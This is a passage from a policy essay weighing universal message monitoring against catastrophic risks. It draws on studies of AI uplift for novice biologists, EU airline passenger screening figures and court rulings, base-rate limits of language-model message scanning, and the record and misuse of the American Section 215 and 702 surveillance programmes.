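People most often expect such a recipe to appear in biology, and researchers have begun to test whether AI brings it closer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading chatbots and the internet, while the others had only the internet. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

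Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. However, the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

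AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' chat transcripts and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, which helps explain the gap between these results. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Another plausible explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people cannot learn from text, but Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic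 laboratory skills.

The trial is therefore reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less so about today's. More accurate advice should help novices, though not necessarily enough for many more to finish the work. None of these studies tested whether a novice could make and release something that would kill a million people. They also measured only ability, not how many people would want to do this.

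Trained scientists may be the more immediate concern. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder, in *Anthropic report* (2026), counts five such cases and stresses that no law required the company to act.

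### What a lone attacker would write

Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a novice working without outside help, so they blocked email, WhatsApp and similar tools. An attacker who worked this way would message nobody about the project, so universal message monitoring would find nothing. The attacker's chatbot conversations would reveal far more, since the participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day. The company running the chatbot could read those conversations, as Anthropic did, unless the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer.

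This is a serious problem for using Bostrom's argument to defend message monitoring, because the danger he describes is greatest when one person can do what once took an organisation. Reading messages would work better against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose members had to recruit, buy equipment and divide up the work. Halving the risk might be a reasonable guess for such groups. For lone attackers, a 5% reduction seems closer, which lowers the benefit in the example from 500 lives saved a year to 50.

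The freedom tag avoids this difficulty because its cameras would see the work itself. Bostrom points out that they would also make encryption irrelevant, since the authorities could see what people typed and saw on their screens. The software would still have to tell an attacker from an ordinary researcher, who might be doing the same physical work.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show how hard it could be to detect preparations for an attack from camera footage. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist, had sent them alone, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. Handling anthrax was part of his job, so detecting the preparations would have meant distinguishing illicit work with it from legitimate work.

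A single country would also get less protection than these figures imply, because a pathogen released abroad could cross the border however carefully the government read its own citizens' messages. Bostrom argues that if one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without reliable controls, including a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy.

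### Controlling materials instead

Nuclear weapons suggest a different approach, which is to control the materials needed to make them. Nielsen quotes the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, who believed that anyone who had the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. The main protections are the difficulty of making plutonium and the controls on its distribution. No terrorist group is believed to have had a nuclear weapon.

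Governments could treat biology similarly. Bostrom himself suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, closer tracking of key equipment, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. These companies could check each order and who placed it. Gounder finds gaps in the present screening of DNA orders in the United States, so this screening could be improved before anyone starts reading private messages.

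Checks on DNA orders are much more precise than reading private messages. Nearly everyone sends messages, but few people order DNA, and the order shows what they want to make. A company can also clear up a false alarm by asking the customer to explain the order, without involving the police. A record of DNA orders would do little to help a government find its political opponents, so these checks add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny.

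These controls would not stop everyone. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly cannot block a state programme, which other countries have to deter. This matters little here, because a state that read its citizens' messages would not use them to stop its own weapons programme. Bostrom's more serious objection is that controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his nuclear example. Total surveillance has a clear advantage only in that case, and no known biological weapon is so easy to make.

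In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies so that researchers can identify the civilization-destroying ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid inventing them. It is hard to predict inventions that nobody has made, but governments could use even an incomplete map to decide which materials to control first.

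### A tyranny that lasts

The potential harm from tyranny can grow too. The economist Bryan Caplan opens his chapter *The totalitarian threat* by noting that brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Hitler's regime fell within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In a passage he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these outcomes were inevitable or lucky.

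Caplan thinks the main obstacle to a lasting tyranny is succession, because each generation of rulers has to find heirs who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, a regime must let those heirs learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. A world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan therefore sees great danger in technology that solves the problem of succession and in movement towards world government. Bostrom's panopticon could bring both. Rulers could use it to watch their possible heirs for signs of doubt.

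Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admitted on Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. He also feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for creating one. The *Stable totalitarianism* overview on the Effective Altruism Forum considers the danger less pressing than some others because several unlikely things would have to happen first, including one regime gaining control over much of the world.

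Caplan's 5% is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over a thousand years. If such a tyranny would be as bad as losing 100 million lives, saving 500 lives a year through monitoring would only offset the harm of raising the annual probability of tyranny by 1 in 200,000, a tenth of Caplan's figure. A supporter of monitoring can reply that an engineered pandemic might also kill hundreds of millions. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, monitoring is worth having only if it lowers the probability of such a pandemic by more than it raises the probability of tyranny.

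Under the table's most favourable assumptions, monitoring lowers the yearly probability of an attack by 1 in 2,000, which would outweigh even a doubling of Caplan's figure. If the yearly probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000 and monitoring prevents 5% of attacks, the reduction is only 1 in 2 million, and a 1% rise in Caplan's figure would cancel it. One country reading its own messages would add much less to the danger of world tyranny than a global panopticon would, but it would also prevent fewer attacks.

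Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that global surveillance would probably increase the total danger. States have committed the worst mass killings so far. The Khmer Rouge, for example, executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world state would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and it would have reason to develop dangerous weapons itself. A commenter replied that Bostrom discusses such downsides and never presents surveillance as a cure for everything. That is fair to Bostrom, but it does not answer the point that a state able to prevent a catastrophe may still prefer to use its power for something else.

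Tabarrok would rely on faster progress, which could produce vaccines and other antidotes before or soon after the dangers appear. This argument is less convincing, because a pathogen can spread around the world in weeks, while making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. He also concedes that guaranteed protection against catastrophe would be worth the loss of liberty, so he and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether surveillance would work.

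Ćirković worries that surveillance could create more people who want to destroy the world. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after persecution in the Cultural Revolution. The effect is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how large it would be. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling their number would not increase it much either.

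Nielsen doubts that the benefits of Bostrom's system would outweigh its harms, but he does not reject all surveillance. He wants researchers to look for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while protecting ordinary freedoms. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, but seems to have done little harm. Unlike a government, however, Apple cannot imprison its customers, and they can buy another phone. Nielsen has not yet said how to design a guarantee that would bind a government.

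## Airline passenger screening in the EU: how many innocent people get flagged

The harm to people whom monitoring wrongly flags (F in the comparison) depends first on their number. Agencies that screen whole populations seldom publish that number, but the European Union's airline passenger screening is an exception. Its software checks everyone who flies into or out of the EU, and many who fly within it, for links to terrorism and serious crime. The system is much milder than universal message monitoring because it checks bookings instead of conversations, covers only travellers and mostly looks for people the police already want.

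### How the screening works

A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It can include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, seat, baggage and travel agent. Passengers supply most of this themselves, and nobody verifies it. Under the PNR Directive, a 2016 law, airlines send the records to a government office called a passenger information unit, usually a day or two before departure. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) describes the two ways the unit's software then checks them.

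The simpler check compares each booking with databases of wanted people and objects, such as Interpol's list of lost and stolen travel documents and the Schengen Information System, which European police forces share. It can find only people and objects that an authority has already listed.

The other check is meant to find people unknown to the police. Analysts write criteria based on past cases, and the software applies them to every booking. One might flag passengers who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug traffickers often use. Others flag luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay, or a journey longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose.

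A staff member must then review every hit, since the software may, for instance, have matched a passenger to a wanted person with the same name. If the reviewer confirms the hit, the unit forwards it to the police, customs or another authority, which decides what to do.

### What the software found

Germany publishes the most detail, in its government's answers to questions from the Left party. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) gives the figures for 2025, and *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) gives those for 2024. The table compares them with the Commission's figures for the EU.

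| | EU, 2018 | EU, 2019 | Germany, 2024 | Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers screened | – | – | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Forwarded after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Share of flags that reviewers dismissed | 84% | 81% | 58% | 59% |
| Wanted person found and action taken | – | – | 10,426 | 12,819 |
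| Of these, arrests | – | – | 1,525 | 1,556 |

The German totals count frequent flyers repeatedly. In 2025 the software flagged 247,042 cases, and reviewers forwarded 100,406 of them. About three quarters of the forwarded cases concerned objects, a category that would include stolen passports, and the government has no data on their outcomes. In 12,819 cases, officers found the passenger and confirmed that he or she was the wanted person. They arrested 1,556 people, refused entry to 458, and mostly questioned, searched, located or discreetly observed the rest. So about 5% of the software's flags led to a recorded measure against a person, and 0.6% led to an arrest.

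Arresting more than 1,500 wanted people a year is a real benefit, but the government keeps no breakdown by type of offence, so we don't know how many of the arrests relate to terrorism. One of the six cases the Commission uses to illustrate the screening involved terrorism. The preset criteria flagged a passenger as possibly heading for a training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the person belonged to a violent extremist organisation.

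That case is the closest to the aim of message monitoring, because an unknown person was identified through behaviour. But the criteria produced only 4,615 of Germany's cases in 2025, under 2% of the total, so the German figures almost entirely measure the easier task of matching names and documents against a list. The government does not say how many of the 4,615 remained after review. The Federal Police had requested 53 of the 83 sets of criteria in use in October 2025, customs 27, and the Federal Criminal Police Office, which investigates terrorism, three. Most of the sets are therefore probably meant to detect smuggling and border offences.

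Screening more people led to more checks but hardly any more arrests. Germany processed 23 million more passengers in 2025 than in 2024, and the software's flags rose in proportion, by 15%. Recorded measures against wanted people rose faster, by 23%, mostly because officers carried out 1,500 more open checks. Arrests rose by 2%, or 31 people. One year of data is too little to show whether wider screening finds more dangerous people.

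### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union called the system "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, but upheld the Directive on condition that states read it narrowly. The judges noted that at least five out of six automatic hits in 2018 and 2019 were wrong, though the share is slightly lower in the Commission's figures for 2019. They held that these errors made the system less useful but not unsuitable, provided that the human review worked properly.

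According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel. The software may check passengers only against databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking. The criteria for flagging passengers must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and must not discriminate, even indirectly. After six months, a state may keep a passenger's data only if it has objective evidence of a risk.

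The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weight without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer cannot check the result and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

A language model reading messages might technically comply with this rule, since its operator can stop it from learning between updates and write down in advance what it should look for. But the Court's reasons apply more strongly to a language model than to a list of travel criteria, because a model can produce a fluent explanation of why it flagged someone that may not describe what actually determined the score. The rule also rests on the word "pre-determined" in the Directive. A new law on messages could omit that word, although the right to an effective remedy would still apply. Wernick, Medlar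 and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, point out that the EU's later AI Act allows police to use self-learning systems under certain conditions, though they think the Court's limits may prevail for passenger data.

In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the campaign network EDRi objected that the Court had set no minimum for precision. It argued that if error rates above 80% are only "some margin of error", states can use software as inaccurate as they like so long as somebody reviews the results. EDRi is right about the ruling, but low precision does little harm when a clerk can clear a passenger by comparing two dates of birth. To check a flagged message, however, an analyst has to read a private conversation, which is itself an intrusion.

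The Court's limit on storage seems to work. In 2025 Germany automatically deleted 585.5 million records when they reached the six-month limit, and kept 398,886 with the identifying details masked. The limit on screening flights inside the EU has been weaker. The Court said that a state could screen all of them only while it faced a genuine terrorist threat, and otherwise had to select routes for good reasons. By the end of 2025 Germany was screening every incoming route from the rest of the EU and 235 outgoing ones. That may be lawful. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), a state that assesses flights individually and keeps reviewing its choices can end up covering practically all of them without acting indiscriminately. The European Commission is exploring similar systems for ships, roads and railways, according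 to its *Passenger name record (PNR)*.

### From passengers to plotters

Suppose 100 people in a country of 50 million are planning attacks, and the software catches 90 of them. The table shows its precision, the share of flags that are correct, at three error rates. Britain has recently foiled three or four late-stage plots a year, so 100 plotters may be too high an estimate, and the last column repeats the calculation for ten.

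| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision with 100 plotters | Precision with 10 plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 15% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | 64% | 15% |

The first row is close to what passenger screening achieves, since the German software flags about one passenger in 700. Wernick and colleagues cite a similar calculation for the EU, in which software that is 99.9% accurate would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year. They add that removing bias from the software would not solve this, because the false flags result from how rare terrorists are.

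The table is based on an optimistic assumption about the software, that its operator can cut false positives a thousandfold and still catch 90% of plotters.

These rates are also per person, and software that judges messages one at a time has to be far more accurate. At 40 messages a day, each person sends 14,600 a year. An error rate of one in a million messages would produce 730,000 false alarms a year across 730 billion messages. If the errors fell at random, about 1.4% of the population would have at least one innocent message flagged each year. To flag only one innocent person in a million, the software could make no more than one mistake in 14.6 billion messages.

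### Whether better AI solves the problem

The base-rate calculation shows how accurate the software would need to be, but not that software will never be that accurate. Further stages of review also make the target much easier to reach. Suppose the first model raises 730,000 false alarms and catches 90 plotters. A stronger model, which reads the surrounding conversation, dismisses 99% of the false alarms, and a human analyst dismisses 90% of the rest. If each of these two reviews also wrongly dismisses 5% of the plotters it receives, the police get 81 real cases and 730 false ones. About 10% of the cases are then real, which is a higher rate than for some tips from the public that police follow up.

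An operator could do better still by assessing all of a person's messages together instead of judging each one separately. A plotter probably writes about the plan more than once, and a model that can read years of someone's chats might notice that "the bomb" is a nightclub or a level in a video game. Models can now read long conversations cheaply, so the case against monitoring that rests on base rates alone gets weaker with every generation of AI.

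But the calculation assumed that the second and third stages make their mistakes independently of the first. In practice, a message that misleads one reader is likely to mislead the next. Suppose 5% of the false alarms look threatening to anyone who does not know the writer, and the stronger model and the analyst each pass on half of those. The police would then receive about 9,800 false cases a year along with the 81 real ones, and precision would fall from 10% to under 1%. Adding stages helps only if a later reviewer has information that the earlier ones lacked.

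People also make correlated mistakes, sometimes because nobody wants to be the one who dismissed a real threat. In January 2010, when snow had closed Robin Hood Airport in South Yorkshire, Paul Chambers joked on Twitter that he would blow it up if it did not reopen in time for his flight. The airport's security manager judged the threat not credible but had to report it anyway. Police arrested Chambers at work, he lost his job, and two courts found him guilty before the High Court quashed the conviction in 2012. His post was public, and everyone who handled the case could read it in full. Private chats contain far more jokes like this, along with song lyrics, fiction, angry exaggeration and journalists' conversations with extremists.

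No government is known to have published error rates for a language model that reads private messages for attack plans, so nobody outside the agencies can say how often a current one would make such mistakes. Tests on collections of extremist posts are a poor substitute, because such posts are far more common in the collections than in real life. If a model catches 95% of extremists and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, 95% of its flags will be right on a test with equal numbers of each. Among 50 million people with 100 plotters, only about one in 26,000 of its flags would be right.

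An agency with access to everyone's messages could measure false positives well enough by checking a large sample of what the model flagged. Measuring how many plotters the model misses is much harder. Because a language model can work from written instructions, the shortage of past plotters is less of an obstacle to building the system than it used to be, but it still prevents a proper test. If Britain tried a model on the messages behind the 43 late-stage plots it foiled between 2017 and 2024, and the model caught 39, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%. The authorities also found those plots by existing methods, so the test would reveal little about the additional plots that monitoring is supposed to catch.

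Errors are also likely to be more common in some languages than others, since models are trained on far more text in English than in, say, Somali or Kurdish. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. Today's models translate much better, but if 5% of the population writes in languages or dialects in which the error rate is ten times higher, those people will receive about a third of all false flags. Such a system would be difficult to reconcile with the Court's ban on indirect discrimination in passenger screening, even if its instructions never mentioned religion or origin.

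### What happens to a person wrongly flagged

Most passengers whom the EU's software wrongly flags never find out, because a reviewer dismisses the hit. If the reviewer confirms it, the passenger may face questions, a search or a missed connection. The review can catch mistaken identity, but it doesn't check whether the person on a watch list belongs there. In 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the American no-fly list. An FBI agent had filled in a form wrongly, and it took her nine years and a federal trial to establish the mistake.

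Europeans have better protection on paper. The European Data Protection Board says that a unit must not forward a hit unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The authorities must enable an affected person to understand how the criteria and programs work, though they need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the person goes to court, both the judge and the person must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, but the person can be refused access where state security is at risk. A government could invoke that exception in many terrorism cases. These rights are also of little use to people who do not know they have been flagged. The German measures in 2025 included 2,549 that involved discreet observation or covert checks.

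The public may tolerate many innocent people being flagged. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults about screening travellers and estimated the false-positive rates they would accept in exchange for safety. The rates were 14.7% for air travel, about one innocent passenger in seven, and 9.7% for sea travel. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain this tolerance, but they also wonder whether people can properly account for harm to others. The survey was about travel, and respondents might be less tolerant of someone reading their messages.

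The harm that message monitoring does to innocent people can be roughly compared with the lives it saves. In the more favourable example above, with independent errors, police receive 730 false cases a year. The middle British estimate was 0.16 lives saved a year, so police would investigate about 4,600 innocent people for each life saved. If an investigation is on average as bad as losing a week of life, the harm adds up to nearly 90 years per life saved, about twice the gain from saving someone with 45 years left to live. With the high estimate of 1.8 lives saved a year, the harm falls to about eight years per life saved, and monitoring does much more good than harm by this measure. With correlated errors and 9,800 false cases a year, the harm is about 105 years per life saved even on the high estimate, so monitoring does more harm than good, before counting any loss of free speech or added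 risk of tyranny.

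## The American bulk programmes: what they found and how they were misused

Passenger screening shows how many people a system flags, but not how many attacks it prevents. The best public evidence on prevention comes from two American programmes that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed in June 2013. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of nearly all phone calls in the United States. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it collects the messages of selected foreigners abroad. Universal message monitoring would go further than either, because it would cover everyone, like the phone programme, and read content, like the Section 702 programme.

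### Searching outward from a suspect's number

President George W. Bush authorised the bulk collection of phone records in October 2001. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, first approved it under Section 215 in May 2006. Every day, phone companies sent the NSA the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years, and nobody looked at most of them.

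An analyst had to start from a particular phone number, and one of 22 officials first had to agree that there was reasonable suspicion linking it to terrorism. The software then showed the numbers that had been in contact with it, the numbers that had been in contact with those, and so on up to three steps away. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) gives an example in which every number has 75 new contacts, so a search reaches 5,625 numbers at the second step and more than 420,000 at the third.

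In 2012 the NSA started its searches from about 300 phone numbers, and the results could have included over 120 million numbers. From late that year, the court let the NSA store such results in a separate database, which analysts could search without meeting the suspicion test again. Suspicion of a few hundred numbers could therefore expose the call records of much of the country. The NSA said it never searched the full collection for suspicious patterns. Universal message monitoring would search everyone's messages for such patterns, because it would have no suspect to start from.

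### Dozens of plots, or none

After the leak, officials said the two programmes had stopped dozens of attacks. President Obama spoke of at least 50 averted threats. These claims rested on a list of 54 cases in which, according to the intelligence agencies, one or both programmes had "contributed to a success story". Only twelve of the 54 involved the phone records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan watchdog within the US government, examined classified material on all twelve cases. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In five of the cases, the records helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In most of the others, they repeated what the FBI had found by other means.

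The best argument for the programme was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his phone number was indirectly linked to one it was tracking in Somalia. The FBI, which had previously investigated Moalin and closed the case, reopened it. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of funding the group. None of them was planning an attack. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* that the FBI waited two months after the tip before tapping his phone, although officials defended the programme mainly for its speed.

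In September 2020 a federal appeals court weakened even this example. In *United States v. Moalin*, the Ninth Circuit held that the bulk collection had broken the law and might well have been unconstitutional. It still upheld the convictions because, after reading the classified file, it concluded that the government had not needed the phone records to justify the wiretap. The judges wrote that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the classified record did not support it.

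Bergen and colleagues, writing for the think tank New America, also tried to find out how American terrorism investigations usually begin. They studied 225 people whom prosecutors had charged over terrorism connected with or inspired by al-Qaeda since the September 2001 attacks, or who had died before facing such charges.

| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
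| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 19 | 8.4% |
| Other intelligence, such as from the CIA or FBI | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| Suspect publicised his own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA, Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| NSA, bulk phone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA, unknown legal authority | 3 | 1.3% |
| Not stopped before an incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

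The four people in the phone-records row are Moalin and his co-defendants. A writer for Lawfare, a website on national-security law, called the study "fatally flawed", and it does have gaps. The origin of more than a quarter of the cases is unclear, and if all of these began with the NSA, its share would rise from 7.5% to 35%. The study also leaves out most plots abroad, where surveillance of foreigners should be most useful. These gaps matter less for the phone records, because the oversight board saw the secret evidence and reached the same conclusion.

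Two of the board's five members disagreed with its assessment of the programme's value. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that the main benefit was having the records immediately available in a crisis, which might not yet have come. This is reasonable, because a programme that uncovers no plots in seven years could still plausibly uncover them as often as one every two or three years on average. But the majority noted that the phone records had given no warning of the New York subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

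Brand also thought the programme could have helped prevent the September 2001 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where he was. The majority answered that the NSA already had the safe house's number and could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI. As with the Manchester Arena bombing, officials had useful information but did not act on it.

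Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of an approved number. It still received 434 million records in 2018 for only 11 targets. The board later found that this version had cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and only one led to an investigation. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. It shut the programme down the following year, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

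### Reading foreign suspects' messages

Section 702 has a much better record. It lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and require American companies to hand over the targets' messages and calls. The court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If an American writes to a target, the agencies receive that message too.

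The strongest example is the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when an unknown person in the United States wrote to ask for the right mixture of ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York to meet his accomplices. Zazi discovered he was under surveillance, abandoned the plan and flew home, where the FBI arrested him. Bergen and colleagues think officials exaggerated the NSA's role. British investigators had reportedly supplied the courier's address, so an ordinary warrant might have been enough. But the emails exposed the plot, and Zazi was preparing to carry it out within days.

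They also show why the same messages could be harder for a universal system to interpret. At a later trial, prosecutors produced an email in which Zazi told the courier that "the marriage is ready". This was alarming to an analyst who knew that the recipient worked for al-Qaeda, but between two people with no known connection to terrorism it would look like news of a wedding. A language model might still have flagged the questions about ingredients, especially if it also had access to Zazi's searches for shops that sold acid.

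The board's separate report on Section 702, published in July 2014, suggests that the Zazi case was not a fluke. In about 30 of the cases on the agencies' list, this surveillance first alerted them to an unknown terrorist or plot. In about 20 others, it helped an existing investigation. Most of the cases involved only foreign countries. When the board reviewed the programme again in 2023, a majority wanted stricter limits, but the board still concluded that the programme made the country safer.

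The government also says that over 60% of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of secret intelligence, relies on Section 702. That figure shows how much officials use the programme, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks the programme stops, because the brief also covers hackers, spies and foreign governments.

### Britain's opposite verdict on bulk data

A British review was more favourable to bulk collection. In 2016 David Anderson, the lawyer who later checked the internal reviews of the 2017 attacks, led the *Bulk Powers Review* for the government. His small, security-cleared team questioned the intelligence agencies and studied internal documents and about 60 cases. Anderson found a proven operational case for intercepting international communications and collecting phone and internet records in bulk, and for holding large sets of personal data. He saw a distinct but not yet proven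 case for hacking devices in bulk. Other methods could sometimes have produced the same results, but they were often slower, more expensive, more dangerous or more intrusive.

Anderson and the American board disagreed less than they appear to, because they applied different tests. If bulk records helped MI5 find a suspect's contacts in an hour instead of a week, Anderson could count that as a benefit. The American board wanted evidence that the extra speed had changed the result. Anderson also considered cyberattacks, espionage and other crimes, not just terrorism. The government had not asked him to decide whether the powers were proportionate, so his findings show that they were useful but not that their benefits exceeded their harms.

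The two American programmes performed so differently mainly because the FBI had a good substitute for only one of them. It could already obtain a suspect's phone records from the phone companies, so collecting everyone else's mostly saved time. It had no equally easy way to read what al-Qaeda members abroad were writing. Content is also more likely than metadata to reveal a plan.

Starting with a suspect also makes the results far more precise. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people who write to terrorism suspects is planning an attack, and software detects 90% of plotters while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 1,000. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.2% when the same software screened a population of 50 million containing 100 plotters. Universal message monitoring would add the benefit of reading content but lose that of starting with a suspect.

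These programmes also give some evidence of the share of alerts that would be new to the authorities. The middle column of the British estimate used 70%. For Section 702, the board's figures imply about 60%, which would lower the estimate from 0.16 lives saved a year to 0.14. For the second phone programme, the share was two reports out of 15, which would lower the estimate to 0.03, or one life every 33 years. The share should be higher for a system that reads content than for one limited to phone records. But the agencies chose the Section 702 cases as successes, so 60% is probably too high.

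### How officials broke the rules

NSA staff broke the rules on phone records for years, apparently without meaning to. From 2006 until early 2009, their software compared each day's new records with an "alert list". By the end, the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the court's suspicion test. The NSA said it had thought the test applied only to archived records, but Judge Reggie Walton said this explanation "strains credulity". The agency's director, Keith Alexander, admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. Officials had therefore given the court inaccurate descriptions of it under oath.

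Brand drew some reassurance from this episode because the government had reported the violations itself and the court had made it correct them, years before Snowden's leak. The majority also found no evidence of bad faith or significant intentional misuse. But the court depended on the NSA to describe its own system, and daily violations continued for more than two years.

The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data affected more people. Its agents may search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, but only if the search is likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion released in May 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. Agents had searched for:

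- 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd
- people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had foreign links that justified a search
- victims, witnesses and relatives named in police reports on homicides.

Another opinion, released that July, revealed improper searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

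These searches included people on both the left and the right, so they do not look like one party's campaign against another. Many probably resulted from agents misunderstanding the rules or checking names in large batches. They are still a clear example of mission creep. Congress had authorised surveillance of foreigners abroad, and FBI agents used the results to look up American protesters and political donors because the database was available and easy to search. An AI system could check a list of 19,000 donors just as easily and also summarise what each had written.

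The FBI then tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Some 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims of a single hacking campaign. The fall shows that oversight can work once somebody discovers the problem, and suggests that the FBI had not needed most of the earlier searches. The board's 2023 report, quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), found that agencies had not shown that searches for Americans had "nearly as significant value" as the programme overall.

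The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the board can no longer issue critical reports. Much of the evidence in this section exists because the board could read secret files and publish what it found. Anyone who relies on independent oversight to make message monitoring safe has to explain how that oversight would survive a president who wanted to end it.

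### What people stopped reading

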